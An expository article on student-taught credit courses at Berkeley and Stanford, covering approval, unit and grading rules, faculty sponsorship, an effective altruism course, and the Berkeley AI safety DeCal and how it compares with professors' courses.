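# Student-taught university courses for credit on AI alignment

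## What a student-taught credit course is

A student-taught credit course is a university course that undergraduates design and lead, that counts toward a degree, and for which a faculty member is formally responsible. The University of California, Berkeley, has offered such courses since the 1980s. Students call them DeCals, after the student organisation Democratic Education at Cal, and the university numbers them 98 (lower division) and 198 (upper division). Berkeley offers over 300 a year across more than 60 departments, according to its catalogue page *On-Campus Opportunities*. They can cover almost any subject. UC Berkeley's *Lower Division DeCals*, the English department's list for spring 2026, includes courses on book bans, swing dancing and the Percy Jackson novels, and one on Stoicism and dystopia that covers "AI takeover", nuclear war and zombies. Stanford has a smaller scheme,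 officially called student-initiated courses, which offered six courses in autumn 2011, according to The Stanford Daily's *Professor Undergraduate* (2011).

The facilitator is the student who designs and leads the course. The faculty sponsor is the professor who supervises it. The sponsor is usually also the instructor of record, the person the university holds responsible for the course and its final grades.

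The University of California Academic Senate's *Regulations of the Academic Senate* allow only regularly appointed instructors to have "substantial responsibility for the content and conduct" of an approved course. Read literally, this rule seems hard to reconcile with an undergraduate choosing every reading. Berkeley addresses this by treating the course as the faculty sponsor's own. The sponsor checklist in its *Course Proposal Form for Student-Facilitated Courses* makes sponsors responsible "with the same level of obligation as for the courses you teach". Stanford likewise bars undergraduates from being listed as instructors. The rules therefore make a professor formally responsible for a course that a student teaches, but they are much less clear about how closely the professor must supervise it.

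Several other arrangements resemble this one, and the differences lie mostly in who chooses the content and who answers for it.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the content | Who answers for it | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student-taught credit course | The facilitator, with the sponsor's approval | The faculty sponsor | Units, pass/fail |
| Uncredited reading group | A student club | The club | None |
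| Independent study | One student, with a supervisor's approval | The supervising professor | Units for that student |
| Teaching assistantship | The professor | The professor | Pay or units for the assistant |
| Professor's course | The professor | The professor | Units, usually with a letter grade |

A student-taught credit course can have the same students and readings as a reading group, and differs only in having a sponsor, units and a grade. The distinction from independent study used to be less clear. Stanford students once ran their courses as Directed Reading, the university's name for supervised individual work, until the Faculty Senate decided that a class for other students did not fit the definition. At Berkeley, facilitators may not enrol in the course they lead, but if the department allows it, they may earn units for the work through a separate independent study with the sponsor.

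### Where the two schemes came from

Berkeley students helped create credit courses well before DeCal existed. After the Free Speech Movement of 1964, a faculty committee led by the English professor Charles Muscatine proposed a way to turn student suggestions into courses, and the university set up a Board of Educational Development to approve experimental courses that no department could support. According to Polly Pagenhart's *Timeline*, a chronology compiled around 2005, students founded a centre in 1967 to develop courses and take them to the board. One founder had just come from San Francisco State. By SF State's own history, three students there had started teaching classes in the autumn of 1965 and drew 170 enrolments.

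The board lasted until a course became a political problem. In 1968 it approved a student's proposal for a course on racism with lectures by Eldridge Cleaver, the Black Panther Party's minister of information. Fallows reported at the time, in *Busting Cleaver*, that the board first changed the plan so that Cleaver would lecture once a week, a professor or another guest would give the second weekly lecture, and professors would criticise Cleaver's lectures in section meetings. The Regents, who govern the university, still voted 10 to 8 to limit guest lecturers to a single appearance and to strip the board of its power to create courses. Pagenhart instead writes that the Academic Senate, the faculty's governing body, withdrew that power in 1969. In both accounts, the students' centre could no longer offer courses for credit by 1970, because nobody was left to grant it.

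DeCal traces its start to 1980, when the education professor John Hurst and a group of students offered a course called Education for Democratic Action. A student group with its own catalogue of classes followed in 1981 and took the name DeCal in 1985. *John G. Hurst*, a memorial by colleagues published by the University of California Academic Senate, is vaguer on dates but consistent with this account. It credits Hurst with a leading part in "the program that came to be known as DeCal" and adds that some faculty had serious reservations at first. *Spring could bring student-taught classes* (Case, 2004), a student press article, gave the programme's age as more than 20 years, which fits a start in 1980 or 1981 but not in 1985. It reported over 100 courses and 3,000 students a semester.

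Berkeley introduced its current paperwork for student-taught courses after another scandal. A student newspaper's reporting on a male sexuality course, whose facilitator had allegedly assigned pornography as homework, led to a task force in 2002. The task force defended student-taught courses but asked for more faculty and staff support. In late summer 2003, the Academic Senate introduced a standard proposal form and checklists for students, sponsors and department chairs.

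Stanford wrote its rules at almost the same time. Stanford's *Student Initiated Courses* records that the Faculty Senate approved such courses so that undergraduates could take a more active part in shaping the curriculum. The Senate recommended that departments willing to sponsor them set up a quick review process during 2003–04 and decide on each proposal within three months. From 2004–05 the courses were to stop running as Directed Reading. Since such courses already existed, the Senate was formalizing an established practice, much as Berkeley was.

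### Units, hours and pass/fail grading

Universities measure credit in units of student work. Across the University of California, one unit means three hours of work a week for a term, including class time, reading and assignments. Berkeley's proposal form gives this as at least 45 hours over a 15-week semester. Stanford's *Unit of Credit* also sets three hours a week, but for a ten-week quarter, or about 30 hours. A two-unit course therefore takes at least 90 hours at Berkeley and about 60 at Stanford, which makes the Stanford course worth about one and a third Berkeley units. The usual split is one hour in class to two outside it, a ratio that also appears in the federal definition of a credit hour, which FindLaw reproduces.

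One unit implies three hours of work a week, so a one-unit course that meets for an hour leaves two hours for everything else, perhaps enough to read one research paper carefully. A facilitator who wants to assign more has to request more units and show how students will spend the hours. Workloads vary among the courses on the English department's list. Its two-unit course on book bans meets for an hour and a half a week and has five to six hours of outside work, somewhat more than the six hours in total that two units imply. A one-unit course on the cartoon *Avatar: The Last Airbender* meets for two hours and has about an hour and a half of outside work, some of it spent watching episodes.

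Once a student passes, the units go on the transcript, the university's official record of courses and grades, and count toward a degree up to a limit. UC Berkeley's *Academic Policies*, in the 2022–23 edition, caps group study, independent study and field study together at 16 units toward a bachelor's degree and four units in any one semester. A Berkeley degree normally takes 120 units, so these units can make up at most about 13 per cent of it. The cap also affects facilitators, because the independent study units they receive for teaching count toward the same 16. Stanford limits each student-initiated course to two units and counts it only as an "activity course" toward the degree.

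Both universities grade these courses pass/fail. Berkeley records Passed or Not Passed, and Stanford records Satisfactory or No Credit. A pass doesn't affect a student's grade point average, the unit-weighted average of letter grades that graduate schools and employers look at. At Berkeley, passing requires work worth at least a C-minus.

If a student with a 3.5 average over 12 letter-graded units adds a two-unit course for a letter grade, a C-minus would lower the average to 3.24 and an A would raise it to 3.57. With pass/fail grading, the average stays at 3.5 whatever the result, though a student who receives a Not Passed earns no units.

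Pass/fail grading lets a philosophy student try a technical subject while risking only their time, but it also means that doing better than the minimum doesn't improve anyone's transcript. It weakens any influence a facilitator with strong opinions might have over classmates who disagree, since a dissenting essay only has to earn a C-minus. Some of that influence remains, because someone still has to decide what work earns a C-minus.

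### AI alignment as a subject for student teachers

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their designers or users intend. Developers mostly train modern systems by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than writing down what the systems should do, so a system may learn something other than what they intended. A course on alignment typically covers reinforcement learning from human feedback (people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer), mechanistic interpretability (working out what computations a trained network performs) and scalable oversight (how people can check work that they could not easily do themselves). Some courses add theory about idealised agents that plan perfectly. AI safety is the wider field concerned with preventing harm from AI systems. It also covers deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks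 or making biological weapons, as well as unreliability and what companies and governments should do about all these problems. A course on "AI safety" can therefore reasonably spend half its weeks on policy, which would be too much for a course on "alignment".

Students came to teach the subject largely because few professors did. An instructor opening a graduate course on alignment in the winter of 2024 knew of only four earlier regular courses at major universities, three of them less than six months old. That is one person's knowledge rather than a survey, and the number has very probably grown since. Much of the founding literature was also written outside universities and scattered across the internet, so a keen undergraduate could know it better than most professors. Student-taught courses suit such gaps. The head of Stanford's programme told the Stanford Daily in 2011 that "probably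 the number one requirement" was that no other department offered the course. Berkeley offers a precedent. In describing the *Center for Participation Education Catalogue, Spring 1970* (1969), archivists credit the Center for Participant Education, a student group, with pioneering courses in Black studies, women's studies and environmental studies. Fallows reported that more than 20 of the old board's 60 or so courses had become permanent. Evidence of student demand for alignment courses is harder to find than evidence of short supply. The public record of alignment courses that students have taught for credit is thin and consists mostly of individual cases.

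Alignment fits student-taught course schemes awkwardly in some respects, because its central claims are contested, many of the people who want to teach it think the stakes are very high, and a sponsor may know less about it than the facilitator does. It therefore matters who approved each course's syllabus, and whether that person judged the subject or only the form. It also matters who decided which students passed, which may have been a facilitator committed to a cause, a sponsor who never attended, or both. Supervision can mean a professor in the room or a signature at the start of term. These rules also affect whether the reading list can include an essay from an internet forum, how much work an assignment can demand, and how far a course may urge its students toward a view.

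## How Berkeley approves and grades a student-taught course

A Berkeley student who wants to teach a course on AI alignment, as students there have already done with AI safety, must sign the *Course Proposal Form for Student-Facilitated Courses* and get signatures from a faculty sponsor and a department chair. The latest version of the form appears to be from September 2024. The department has to submit a new form every semester, even if the course hasn't changed.

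### Getting a course approved

The Academic Senate does most of its approving before any student is involved. Under the regulations of the University of California Academic Senate, a class counts as a university course only if a Senate body has approved it and an appointed instructor presents it. Berkeley meets this requirement with course numbers that have almost no fixed content. The Committee on Courses of Instruction (COCI), the Senate committee in charge of Berkeley's courses, allows departments to use the numbers 98 and 198 for group study, with topics that change each term. UC Berkeley's 2024–25 catalogue page *School of Information* describes INFO 98 as lectures and discussions on topics "varying from semester to semester". Students can take it for one to four units and repeat it without restriction. The alignment proposal is therefore a request to run one section of an existing course,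 and a department without such a number can't sponsor it.

The student has to find a sponsor in the term before the course runs. Professors and lecturers can sponsor lower-division or upper-division courses, while people with other teaching titles can teach only lower-division courses unless they get individual permission. This may matter for alignment, because some of the people on campus who know it best are likely to be doctoral students. The form has a box for graduate facilitators, so a doctoral student could lead the course, but a professor or lecturer would still have to be responsible for it.

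The sponsor then writes a letter of support explaining, in a sentence or two each, how long they have known the facilitator, how they mentored the development of the syllabus, what academic value the course has, whether it follows university policies, and how they will supervise it. For academic value, the instructions require the topic to engage with scholarly literature or have a substantial creative or technical component. Alignment has plenty of both literature and technical work, so a course on it should meet this requirement.

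One completed packet is public, for a two-unit English course on the television series *Supernatural* proposed for spring 2025. The professor had known the facilitator for one semester, as a student in another class. Asked about mentoring, the professor wrote about reviewing the final version once the syllabus was complete. The professor planned to supervise the course through a weekly check-in with the facilitators. The letter meets the committee's standard, and it describes a professor who became involved after the student had designed the course.

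Cal Blueprint, a student group that taught web programming, also followed this order. Its *Master Timeline*, a set of planning notes from about 2017, has the facilitators write the syllabus first and then ask a professor to review it and sign the form. Two cases are too few to establish what most sponsors do, but if they are typical, facilitators would choose almost all of an alignment course's reading list, subject to the sponsor's veto.

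First-time facilitators also have to attend a workshop run by Berkeley's Student Learning Center before the proposal deadline. They can choose among sessions on collaborative learning, facilitation habits and syllabus design, but an information session doesn't count. The *Supernatural* facilitator finished the training in May 2024, half a year ahead. The workshops cover how to run a class, and no step in the process tests whether the facilitator knows the subject unless the sponsor chooses to check.

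The department chair's approval matters most because the sponsoring department is responsible for the course's academic quality. The chair confirms that the course has the right level and number of units, that the department can provide a room and other resources, and that the sponsor's letter includes a clear plan for mentoring.

The department must file the packet with COCI one month before instruction ends in the preceding term. For spring courses, this is usually the second Wednesday of November, according to the UC Berkeley Physics Department's *Physics DeCal Proposal Info*. The physics department requires proposals a month before that, along with an extra departmental form, and accepts nothing late. Computer science required proposals two weeks before the COCI deadline for spring courses and one week before it for autumn courses, according to Cal Blueprint's *Rails Decal Logistics*,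 which dates from about 2018. An alignment facilitator proposing a spring course through physics would need a sponsor, a syllabus and a training certificate by mid-October, roughly seven weeks after the autumn semester starts.

The Senate's deadline is more flexible. COCI accepts late proposals if the chair or dean explains the delay in a letter or email. The *Supernatural* packet has a submission date of 27 November 2024, two weeks after the second Wednesday of that month.

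It is less clear what COCI does with the packets. UC Berkeley's 2022–23 academic policies describe the committee's copy as "for information". According to the instructions on the 2024 form, COCI will review proposals but, because it receives so many, will not tell departments or facilitators when it has done so. Presumably, a facilitator who hears nothing can go ahead, and the chair is the last person who has to approve the course. Public statements have made this less clear. In *Berkeley offers credit for learning 'how to solve the Rubik's Cube'*, the conservative news site Campus Reform quotes a campus spokesman who said that the administration had "no connection to or control over" such courses and referred questions to the Senate, which did not reply. The administration does not always stay out of these courses, however, since the university suspended one on Palestine in 2016.

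Facilitators may also list the course with DeCal. This is optional and brings publicity but no credit, and DeCal sets its own deadlines.

### Who teaches and who grades

Under the rules, the sponsor is the instructor of record, who approves the syllabus, supervises the facilitator, reports grades to the Registrar and handles student complaints. The facilitator does the teaching. Before the term starts, the two must agree on how supervision will work. Suggested methods include sitting in on classes, reviewing materials and holding regular meetings. The sponsor can choose any of these, so a professor can meet the requirement without ever attending a class.

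UC Santa Cruz once required more of supervising instructors than Berkeley does. The UC Academic Senate's *Appendix III*, a list of exemptions that campuses have obtained from systemwide rules, includes a 1969 Santa Cruz scheme that let an upper-division undergraduate "give" a course to at most 12 lower-division students and required the supervising instructor to attend class meetings. Berkeley needs no exemption because on paper the professor gives the course, and its checklists don't require the professor to attend.

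The official division of work between sponsor and facilitator differs most from actual practice in grading. The student checklist makes the sponsor responsible for "supervising and awarding all final grades", while the faculty checklist has the sponsor "supervising the awarding" of them, which leaves room for someone else to decide the grades. In practice, the facilitator usually does. Under the *Supernatural* syllabus, the facilitators evaluate the coursework. Campus Reform's *Berkeley students teach peers about 'whiteness,' 'decolonizing'* reports that student instructors send grade "recommendations" to the sponsor, who then awards the grades. A sponsor who hasn't read any of the work has little basis for rejecting their recommendations.

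Berkeley treats a grade as final once an instructor files it. The instructor can ask to correct a clerical, computational or procedural error but can't change the grade after reconsidering the work. The sponsor therefore needs to catch any unfair failing grade from a facilitator before grades are filed.

After that, the student has to appeal. Suppose someone in the alignment course argues in every essay that fears of AI takeover are baseless and receives a Not Passed. Berkeley allows appeals when the grader used non-academic criteria, including politics and religion. The student first tries to settle the matter informally with the instructor, and has a year from the end of the semester to start a formal case. A committee of three faculty members and two students, excluding the instructor of record, hears the case and makes a recommendation to COCI, which can change the failing grade to a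 pass.

This appeal is probably the strongest protection dissenting students have against a facilitator who is promoting a cause, but it covers only grades. Facilitators and sponsors also confirm that the course follows Regents and campus policies, but no item on their checklists covers whether the readings include opposing views. An alignment syllabus in which every author expects catastrophe could pass unless the sponsor or chair objected.

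Facilitators can't enrol in their own course because the systemwide rules forbid students to act as readers or assistants in a course they are taking. They can instead take an independent study, numbered 99 (lower-division) or 199. For a 199, the student needs a written proposal and the approval of the supervising instructor, their major adviser and the department chair. The 99 requires a grade point average of 3.3, while the 199 requires 2.0. A second-year student with a 3.1 could therefore be allowed to teach an alignment course but be ineligible for the lower-division credit for teaching it.

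### What the course has to contain

The syllabus must include a weekly schedule of topics, readings and assignments, a list of learning outcomes, the methods of instruction, and an explanation of how students will pass. The checklists also require "explicit academic content" and work beyond attendance. Students must read articles, books or primary sources that put the topic in an academic context, and they must write a paper or complete a project.

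The reading rule doesn't exclude anything. The *Supernatural* syllabus includes scholarly book chapters, tie-in books from the series, a Medium blog post about archangels and the first 15 paragraphs of Plutarch's life of Romulus. By that standard, an alignment course could freely assign essays from internet forums, as long as it also assigned research papers or books. The reading list will probably depend more on the available hours than on the checklist.

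The attendance rule also leaves some room. In the *Supernatural* course, attendance and participation count for 40 per cent of the mark, weekly quizzes for 15, a midterm for 20 and a final project for 25. Berkeley sets the passing grade at C-minus but doesn't fix a percentage. If the facilitator sets it at 70 per cent, a student with full marks for attendance and participation needs only 30 of the remaining 60 points. They could skip the final project and pass with 30 of the 35 points for quizzes and the midterm, which seems to defeat the requirement for a paper or project. An alignment facilitator who borrowed this scheme could prevent this by making the project a condition of passing.

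Courses numbered 98 and 198 are permanently exempt from final exams. Assignments can be due in the last week of classes, but they shouldn't count for much more than earlier work. This discourages making one large research project worth most of the grade, as many technical courses would. Facilitators can keep the project by splitting it into a proposal, a draft or first experiment, and a final write-up, each with its own marks. This is probably better for a student-taught course, since a sponsor can see by mid-semester whether the work is any good.

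The course must also fall within the scope of the department's academic programme. Departments can interpret this broadly. UC Berkeley's spring 2026 list of English DeCals includes a course on sports and music marketing and one that teaches the Lindy Hop. The School of Information has no undergraduate programme, but it ran INFO 98 in spring 2025. An alignment course could plausibly go to computer science, philosophy or information, and if one department turns it down, the facilitator can try another.

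Facilitators also choose whether to number the course 98 (lower-division) or 198 (upper-division). The systemwide regulations ordinarily reserve upper-division courses for students who have taken a lower-division course in the subject or have completed four semesters of college. An alignment course that assumes some knowledge of machine learning would naturally be a 198, and an introduction open to anyone would be a 98. The English department applies the distinction loosely. The *Supernatural* course was a 198, and its only prerequisite was basic skill in reading and writing about literature.

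The form does not cover admission. Some facilitators on the English list admit whoever comes to the first meeting, while others select from applications, which one course judges by "enthusiasm and interest". Choosing students for enthusiasm is harmless for a literary magazine, but an alignment course that did so would mostly get people who already agreed with the facilitator. The appeal rules are little use if no student disagrees.

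### The unit worksheet for an alignment course

Each packet includes a worksheet on which the facilitator multiplies weekly hours by the number of weeks for each kind of work. The total has to reach 45 hours per unit. The table compares the figures from the *Supernatural* packet with those for a two-unit alignment course invented for illustration.

| Kind of work | *Supernatural* course | Imagined alignment course |
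|---|---|---|
| Class time | 1.5 hours × 12 weeks = 18 | 1.5 hours × 12 weeks = 18 |
| Reading | 1 hour × 12 weeks = 12 | 3 hours × 12 weeks = 36 |
| Writing papers | 4 hours × 1 week = 4 | 0.5 hours × 12 weeks = 6 |
| Research and study | 2.5 hours × 12 weeks = 30 | 5 hours × 6 weeks = 30 |
| Other | 3 hours × 12 weeks = 36 (watching episodes) | 0 |
| Total | 100 hours | 90 hours |

If a research paper takes two hours to read carefully and an essay takes one, the 36 hours of reading cover one of each per week. The half-hour of writing is enough for a short response to them. In the 30 hours of research, a student could run a small experiment on an openly available model or write a long review of one line of work, but probably not both.

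The usual six hours a week for two units is based on a 15-week semester, but student-taught courses rarely use all 15 weeks. The last week is a review week without regular classes, and facilitators often need the first few weeks to recruit. The web programming course planned to start three weeks into the semester and ran for 11 weeks. The 90 hours required for two units come to seven and a half hours a week over 12 weeks, and more than eight over 11 weeks. Facilitators who advertise "two units, six hours a week" are therefore either underestimating the work or requiring too few hours.

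Planning for exactly 90 hours is also risky. The *Supernatural* worksheet has 12 weeks of class, but the course met on Mondays, and its syllabus calendar has only 11 meetings after excluding a public holiday and spring break. That reduced class time from 18 hours to 16.5, which made no difference because the plan had ten hours to spare. Losing the same 1.5 hours would leave the alignment course with 88.5, which would officially make it a one-unit course.

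A facilitator can add up to 44 hours to a two-unit course before it reaches the threshold for three. So the worksheet keeps the university from giving too much credit but does little to protect students from too much work. Pass/fail grading probably does more, because students who find the load unreasonable can do less and still pass. The facilitator estimates all these hours, and nobody measures them afterwards.

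A one-unit alignment course is mostly reading and discussion. An hour of class and two hours of reading a week for 12 weeks take 36 of the 45 hours, leaving nine for the required paper or project. That is enough time to write a decent essay but not to learn to run an experiment. The worksheet would allow three units, but ten of the 15 courses on the English list carry two and the other five carry one.

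### Limits on credit

UC Berkeley's current catalogue entry, *INFO 98*, requires Passed/Not Passed grading. To enrol in a 198 course, students need a grade point average of at least 2.0, and students on academic probation can't take any course Passed/Not Passed.

UC Berkeley has limited students to 16 units of group, independent and field study toward a degree since autumn 1983, according to an old catalogue page, though deans can grant exceptions. Students may take at most four of these units in one semester. A two-unit alignment course uses half the semester limit and an eighth of the degree limit. The degree limit will affect few students, since even a facilitator who earned two units of independent study every term would need eight semesters, normally a whole degree, to reach it. The semester limit is easier to reach, because a facilitator who takes two units for teaching and joins someone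 else's two-unit DeCal can take no more of these units that term.

A separate rule limits pass/fail credit of every kind to one third of the units a student passes at Berkeley. For someone who takes all 120 units there, that is 40 units, more than the 16 that group and independent study can supply. A student who transfers in and takes 60 units at Berkeley can have only 20 pass/fail units. If 16 of them came from student-taught courses, only four would remain for taking ordinary courses pass/fail.

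### Why sponsors are scarce

An instructor of record may supervise only one Passed/Not Passed undergraduate course a term, apart from individual study and research, unless the dean approves more. Chairs must confirm that the instructor is within this limit before they sign. Berkeley runs about 150 student-taught courses each semester, so it needs about 150 different instructors of record unless deans make exceptions. The English department would need 15 for its spring 2026 courses, which have room for 505 students.

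Sponsoring a course is also unattractive to professors. According to the checklist, they should reconsider if they don't have the time, and it mentions no pay or relief from other teaching. Facilitators at UCLA, another University of California campus, met the same reluctance when they started a similar scheme. One of them told the Daily Bruin (2006) how hard it was to get professors to support something "that they don't have complete control over". Another person involved thought the time commitment put professors off. Rules like Berkeley's create both worries because they make the professor fully responsible for a course whose content came from someone else.

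The pool of possible sponsors is even smaller for alignment. A computer scientist who already sponsors a programming DeCal can't take on an alignment course in the same term without the dean's approval, and two alignment proposals, one technical and one on policy, can't share a sponsor. Facilitators can instead ask a lecturer, go to another department, or merge two proposals into one course, since the form allows several facilitators. They can also settle for a sponsor who knows little about the subject, which the form doesn't forbid. That may be the most likely outcome, and it weakens every later safeguard, because such a sponsor can check that a syllabus has readings and a project but can't easily tell that a paper is discredited or that an essay marked as a fail was good.

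### How closely people follow the rules

COCI does not seem to have published any report on whether departments comply with these rules, and student newspapers don't seem to have investigated the question from 2024 to 2026. The best recent evidence is the *Supernatural* packet, which is one case from one department. The facilitator had done the training, the professor had answered all five questions, and the worksheet met its threshold. The packet also contains several small errors. Besides the miscounted meetings, the syllabus sets a course grade of F for plagiarism, which a Passed/Not Passed course can't give, and makes the final project due in the review week, although the checklists mention only the last week of classes. The professor's letter confirms that the final version was reviewed.

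None of these errors would have hurt a student, but they suggest that the professor read the syllabus for its general sense, much as professors read their own, without checking it line by line. Whether that is enough depends on the subject. A sponsor with a general knowledge of English literature can judge a course on a television series fairly well this way. A sponsor from outside the field who read an alignment syllabus as quickly would notice a missing project but probably not a one-sided reading list.

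Prospective students can't easily check any of this. The English department's list gives every facilitator's name and email address but leaves out the sponsors. COCI keeps a copy of every proposal, so it could at least count how many packets arrive late or without a supervision plan. It would have a harder time learning what happened once the course began, because facilitators send their end-of-term evaluation of the course to the sponsor, and the form doesn't require the sponsor to pass it on.

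## The student-taught AI safety course at Berkeley

Berkeley students have taught AI safety for credit since about 2023, but they left few public records of the course. An earlier student-taught course (DeCal) on effective altruism left many more, including a syllabus, an account by the president of the club that ran it and a funder's notes on the first class. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many of them consider AI one of the most important causes. The records of the earlier course therefore show more about what happens when Berkeley students teach a subject because they want their classmates to act on it.

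### The Greater Good

Members of Effective Altruists of Berkeley planned The Greater Good in spring 2015 and first taught it that semester. In *Case study*, Jalan describes the third run, in autumn 2016, when he was the club's president. The class was full, with 35 students, and met for two hours a week to discuss moral trade-offs, how to choose between causes and how to reason with numbers. A student teacher usually gave a presentation with breaks for discussion. Students also played two "giving games", in which they chose which charity would receive real money, first in small groups and then individually with $50 each. Grades depended on class participation, short essays and completing the weekly readings.

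The first run had fewer students and more money. Good Ventures gave $10,000 for students to pass on to charities of their choice, according to its *ASUC — Effective Altruists of Berkeley "DeCal" University Course* (2015). The grantmaker Open Philanthropy later interviewed the facilitators, Ajeya Cotra and Oliver Habryka, and two other club members. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Effective Altruists of Berkeley, June 19, 2015* (2015), 18 students applied, the facilitators accepted them all, and 12 to 15 came each week. Each week, every student had $20 to give to one of two charities that the facilitators had picked. When students decided individually, they thought alone for five minutes, asked questions and talked for ten, and thought for another five before choosing. In one class, everyone had to agree on a single charity, which took more than an hour. Students seemed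 to care more when the sum was larger, so the facilitators planned to use group decisions in future.

The games used 30 per cent of the grant, or $3,000. That would cover 150 donations of $20, which is consistent with 13 or 14 students each donating once a week for 11 weeks. The games were probably cheaper by 2016. If each small group had $50, as in the course's undated syllabus, a class of 35 would have given away about $500 in ten groups and $1,750 individually. This is about $64 per student, compared with $167 per enrolled student in 2015.

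The syllabus, *The Greater Good*, links to an article from November 2015, so it must be from a later run than the first. It lists 13 classes and requires students to earn 32 of a possible 40 points to pass. However, the components add up to 70 points, with 14 for short assignments before class, 16 for short responses in class, 20 for two take-home essays and 20 for a written explanation of the final giving decision. The pass mark would be 80 per cent of 40 points but only 46 per cent of 70, in which case a student could skip both take-home essays and still pass comfortably.

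Students also failed automatically if they missed more than three classes or didn't complete an anonymous feedback survey. Both rules seem to be responses to the first run in 2015. Attendance that year was only "ostensibly required", and the facilitators surveyed students' views at the start but never completed the matching survey at the end, so claims about how the course changed students are based on the facilitators' impressions. Cotra thought students had changed their minds about which kinds of charity are effective. Habryka thought many had arrived with no opinion on moral philosophy, or on whether giving should follow evidence, and that the course had done a lot to form their views.

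None of these accounts gives the number of units, but the syllabus suggests that the course was worth one. The 13 two-hour classes take 26 hours. The 26 assigned readings, nearly all short, might take half an hour each, or 13 hours altogether, and two essays at three hours each would bring the total to 45. A two-unit course would have needed 64 hours of work outside class, far more than this syllabus seems to require.

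The facilitators told Open Philanthropy that they had drawn on the authority of effective altruist organisations from the start and had spoken as representatives of a community. The syllabus is built around altruism, consequentialism (judging actions by their results), maximisation and egalitarianism, which students apply to charities and careers before working out their own ethical code. One class covers organisations that spread effective altruism. The winning final project in 2015 was a plan for events where Berkeley students would take the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give away a share of one's income. The six students who designed it were to carry it out as members of the club. The facilitators hoped later runs would attract enough applicants for them to choose students who already leaned towards the principles of effective altruism. Habryka considered the selection of students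 the most important factor in the course's success.

Students still had some room to disagree. Another group in 2015 proposed giving the money to the Berkeley Free Clinic, a local cause that effective altruists would not usually rank highly. The syllabus includes a critique of effective altruism and an article doubting the value of randomised trials, though most of the criticism comes from people within the movement. In the giving games, students could choose any charity as long as it was on the facilitators' list.

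Open Philanthropy's notes cover the funders, guests, voting slips and class dinners, but they don't mention a faculty sponsor. Neither do Jalan's article and the syllabus. Berkeley must have had a sponsor on file for the course to carry credit. The omission doesn't show how closely the sponsor was involved, because the club was reporting to a funder and had little reason to discuss supervision. But someone reading these accounts could easily conclude that the students ran the course alone.

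AI was a small part of the course. One class covered global catastrophic risks, and in that week's giving game students could choose the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre at Cambridge. In 2015, a group also proposed funding joint research between Berkeley's mathematics and computer science departments and institutions like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI alignment.

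### The AI safety DeCal

*Supervised Program for Alignment Research*, an account by Berkeley organisers of their programme SPAR, contains the earliest mention of a DeCal on AI safety. In SPAR, mentors supervised students' alignment research. The organisers started a reading group in autumn 2022 and opened SPAR apparently in early 2023. They required SPAR participants to enrol in "our AI safety DeCal" unless they had already studied the subject in about as much depth as AI Safety Fundamentals, a widely used introductory course outside the university system. The DeCal therefore probably covered similar ground, though the organisers don't describe its content.

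Some students took the DeCal as a condition of joining SPAR, a research programme. The requirement probably affected no more than 34 people, because SPAR received 34 applications from Berkeley, and the 62 applicants from elsewhere could not easily have enrolled in a Berkeley course. The students who took the DeCal to join SPAR had already decided that alignment was worth working on, so they were less likely to challenge a one-sided syllabus.

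The requirement may also have conflicted with Berkeley's limit of four units of group and independent study a semester. The organisers could offer research credit through their faculty adviser, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has written widely about AI risk. It is unclear how many hours SPAR expected, but the campus group's later research projects give a rough idea. BASIS's *Fall 2024 Projects* (2024), a call for applications from the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students, generally lists a minimum of eight to ten hours a week, which is worth about three units. If the research credit counted as independent study, three units of it plus a two-unit DeCal would exceed the limit by one. The student would have had to claim less credit for the research or take the DeCal for one unit.

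It is unclear whether Russell also sponsored the DeCal. Berkeley's limit on how many such courses an instructor can supervise doesn't cover individual research, so he could have done both, but advising the organisers doesn't show that he sponsored their course.

According to an undated profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Berkeley AI Safety Student Initiative, evidently the same group under a slightly different name, runs a DeCal course and a research programme. A survey of AI safety courses cites a 2024 page for the DeCal. The group's autumn 2024 call for research applicants describes five projects but does not mention the course, so the DeCal may no longer have been required for taking part by then. It is unclear whether the course ran in 2025 or 2026.

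The public record doesn't seem to include the course's facilitators, sponsoring department, sponsor, number of units, class size or weekly topics. The 2024 course page presumably gave some of these details, and COCI should have all of them in its copies of the proposals. Without them, people outside Berkeley can't tell whether the sponsor was an alignment researcher or a professor from another field who agreed to sponsor the course as a favour to the students.

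Good Ventures lists a grant of $227,000 to UC Berkeley for the group, almost 23 times the 2015 grant for The Greater Good. Open Philanthropy recommended the $227,000 grant as part of its work on global catastrophic risks. The entry describes the group's work as education, research and policy and does not specify how much, if any, of the money was for the DeCal. The five points that a sponsor must cover in the letter of support do not include outside funding, so a professor could complete the letter without knowing that the students' organisation had a funder with its own views on the subject.

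### How the course compares with professors' courses

The fullest description of the DeCal's content comes from Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Prompting*, a paper about a course they developed at a Japanese university. To place their own course, they reviewed public syllabi and web pages for AI safety courses elsewhere. They describe the Berkeley DeCal as an accessible introduction that combines readings, written reflections and two or three small coding projects. Their comparison with courses that professors teach looks like this:

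| Course | Students | Work | Technical practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley DeCal, Intro to AI Safety | Undergraduates | Readings, two or three small projects | Yes |
| Stanford CS120, Introduction to AI Safety | Undergraduates | Lectures, assignments, final project | Yes |
| Princeton COS597Q, AI Safety | Graduates and undergraduates | Readings, seminar presentations, final talk | Limited |
| Carnegie Mellon 15-783, Trustworthy AI | Mainly graduates | Lectures, assignments or projects | Yes |
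| MIT, ethics courses for engineers | Undergraduates and professionals | Case discussions, essays, policy documents | Limited |

In the last column, "Yes" means that the course requires substantial technical practice, such as attacking a model to find its weaknesses or replicating a paper. The student-taught course gets the same rating as Stanford's and a higher one than Princeton's, but the ratings are questionable. Tan and colleagues rate the DeCal "Yes" but describe it as an introduction with light hands-on work, which fits poorly with their own definition. They rate the Princeton seminar "Limited", yet say it includes coding projects that replicate or extend research papers. By that description, Princeton's students do more demanding technical work than Berkeley's.

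Tan and colleagues call their review illustrative rather than exhaustive, and they based it on what universities had published. They did not visit classes, look at students' work or ask who supervised the DeCal. Their comparison is good evidence that the DeCal's advertised format resembled that of ordinary courses, but not that students learned as much.

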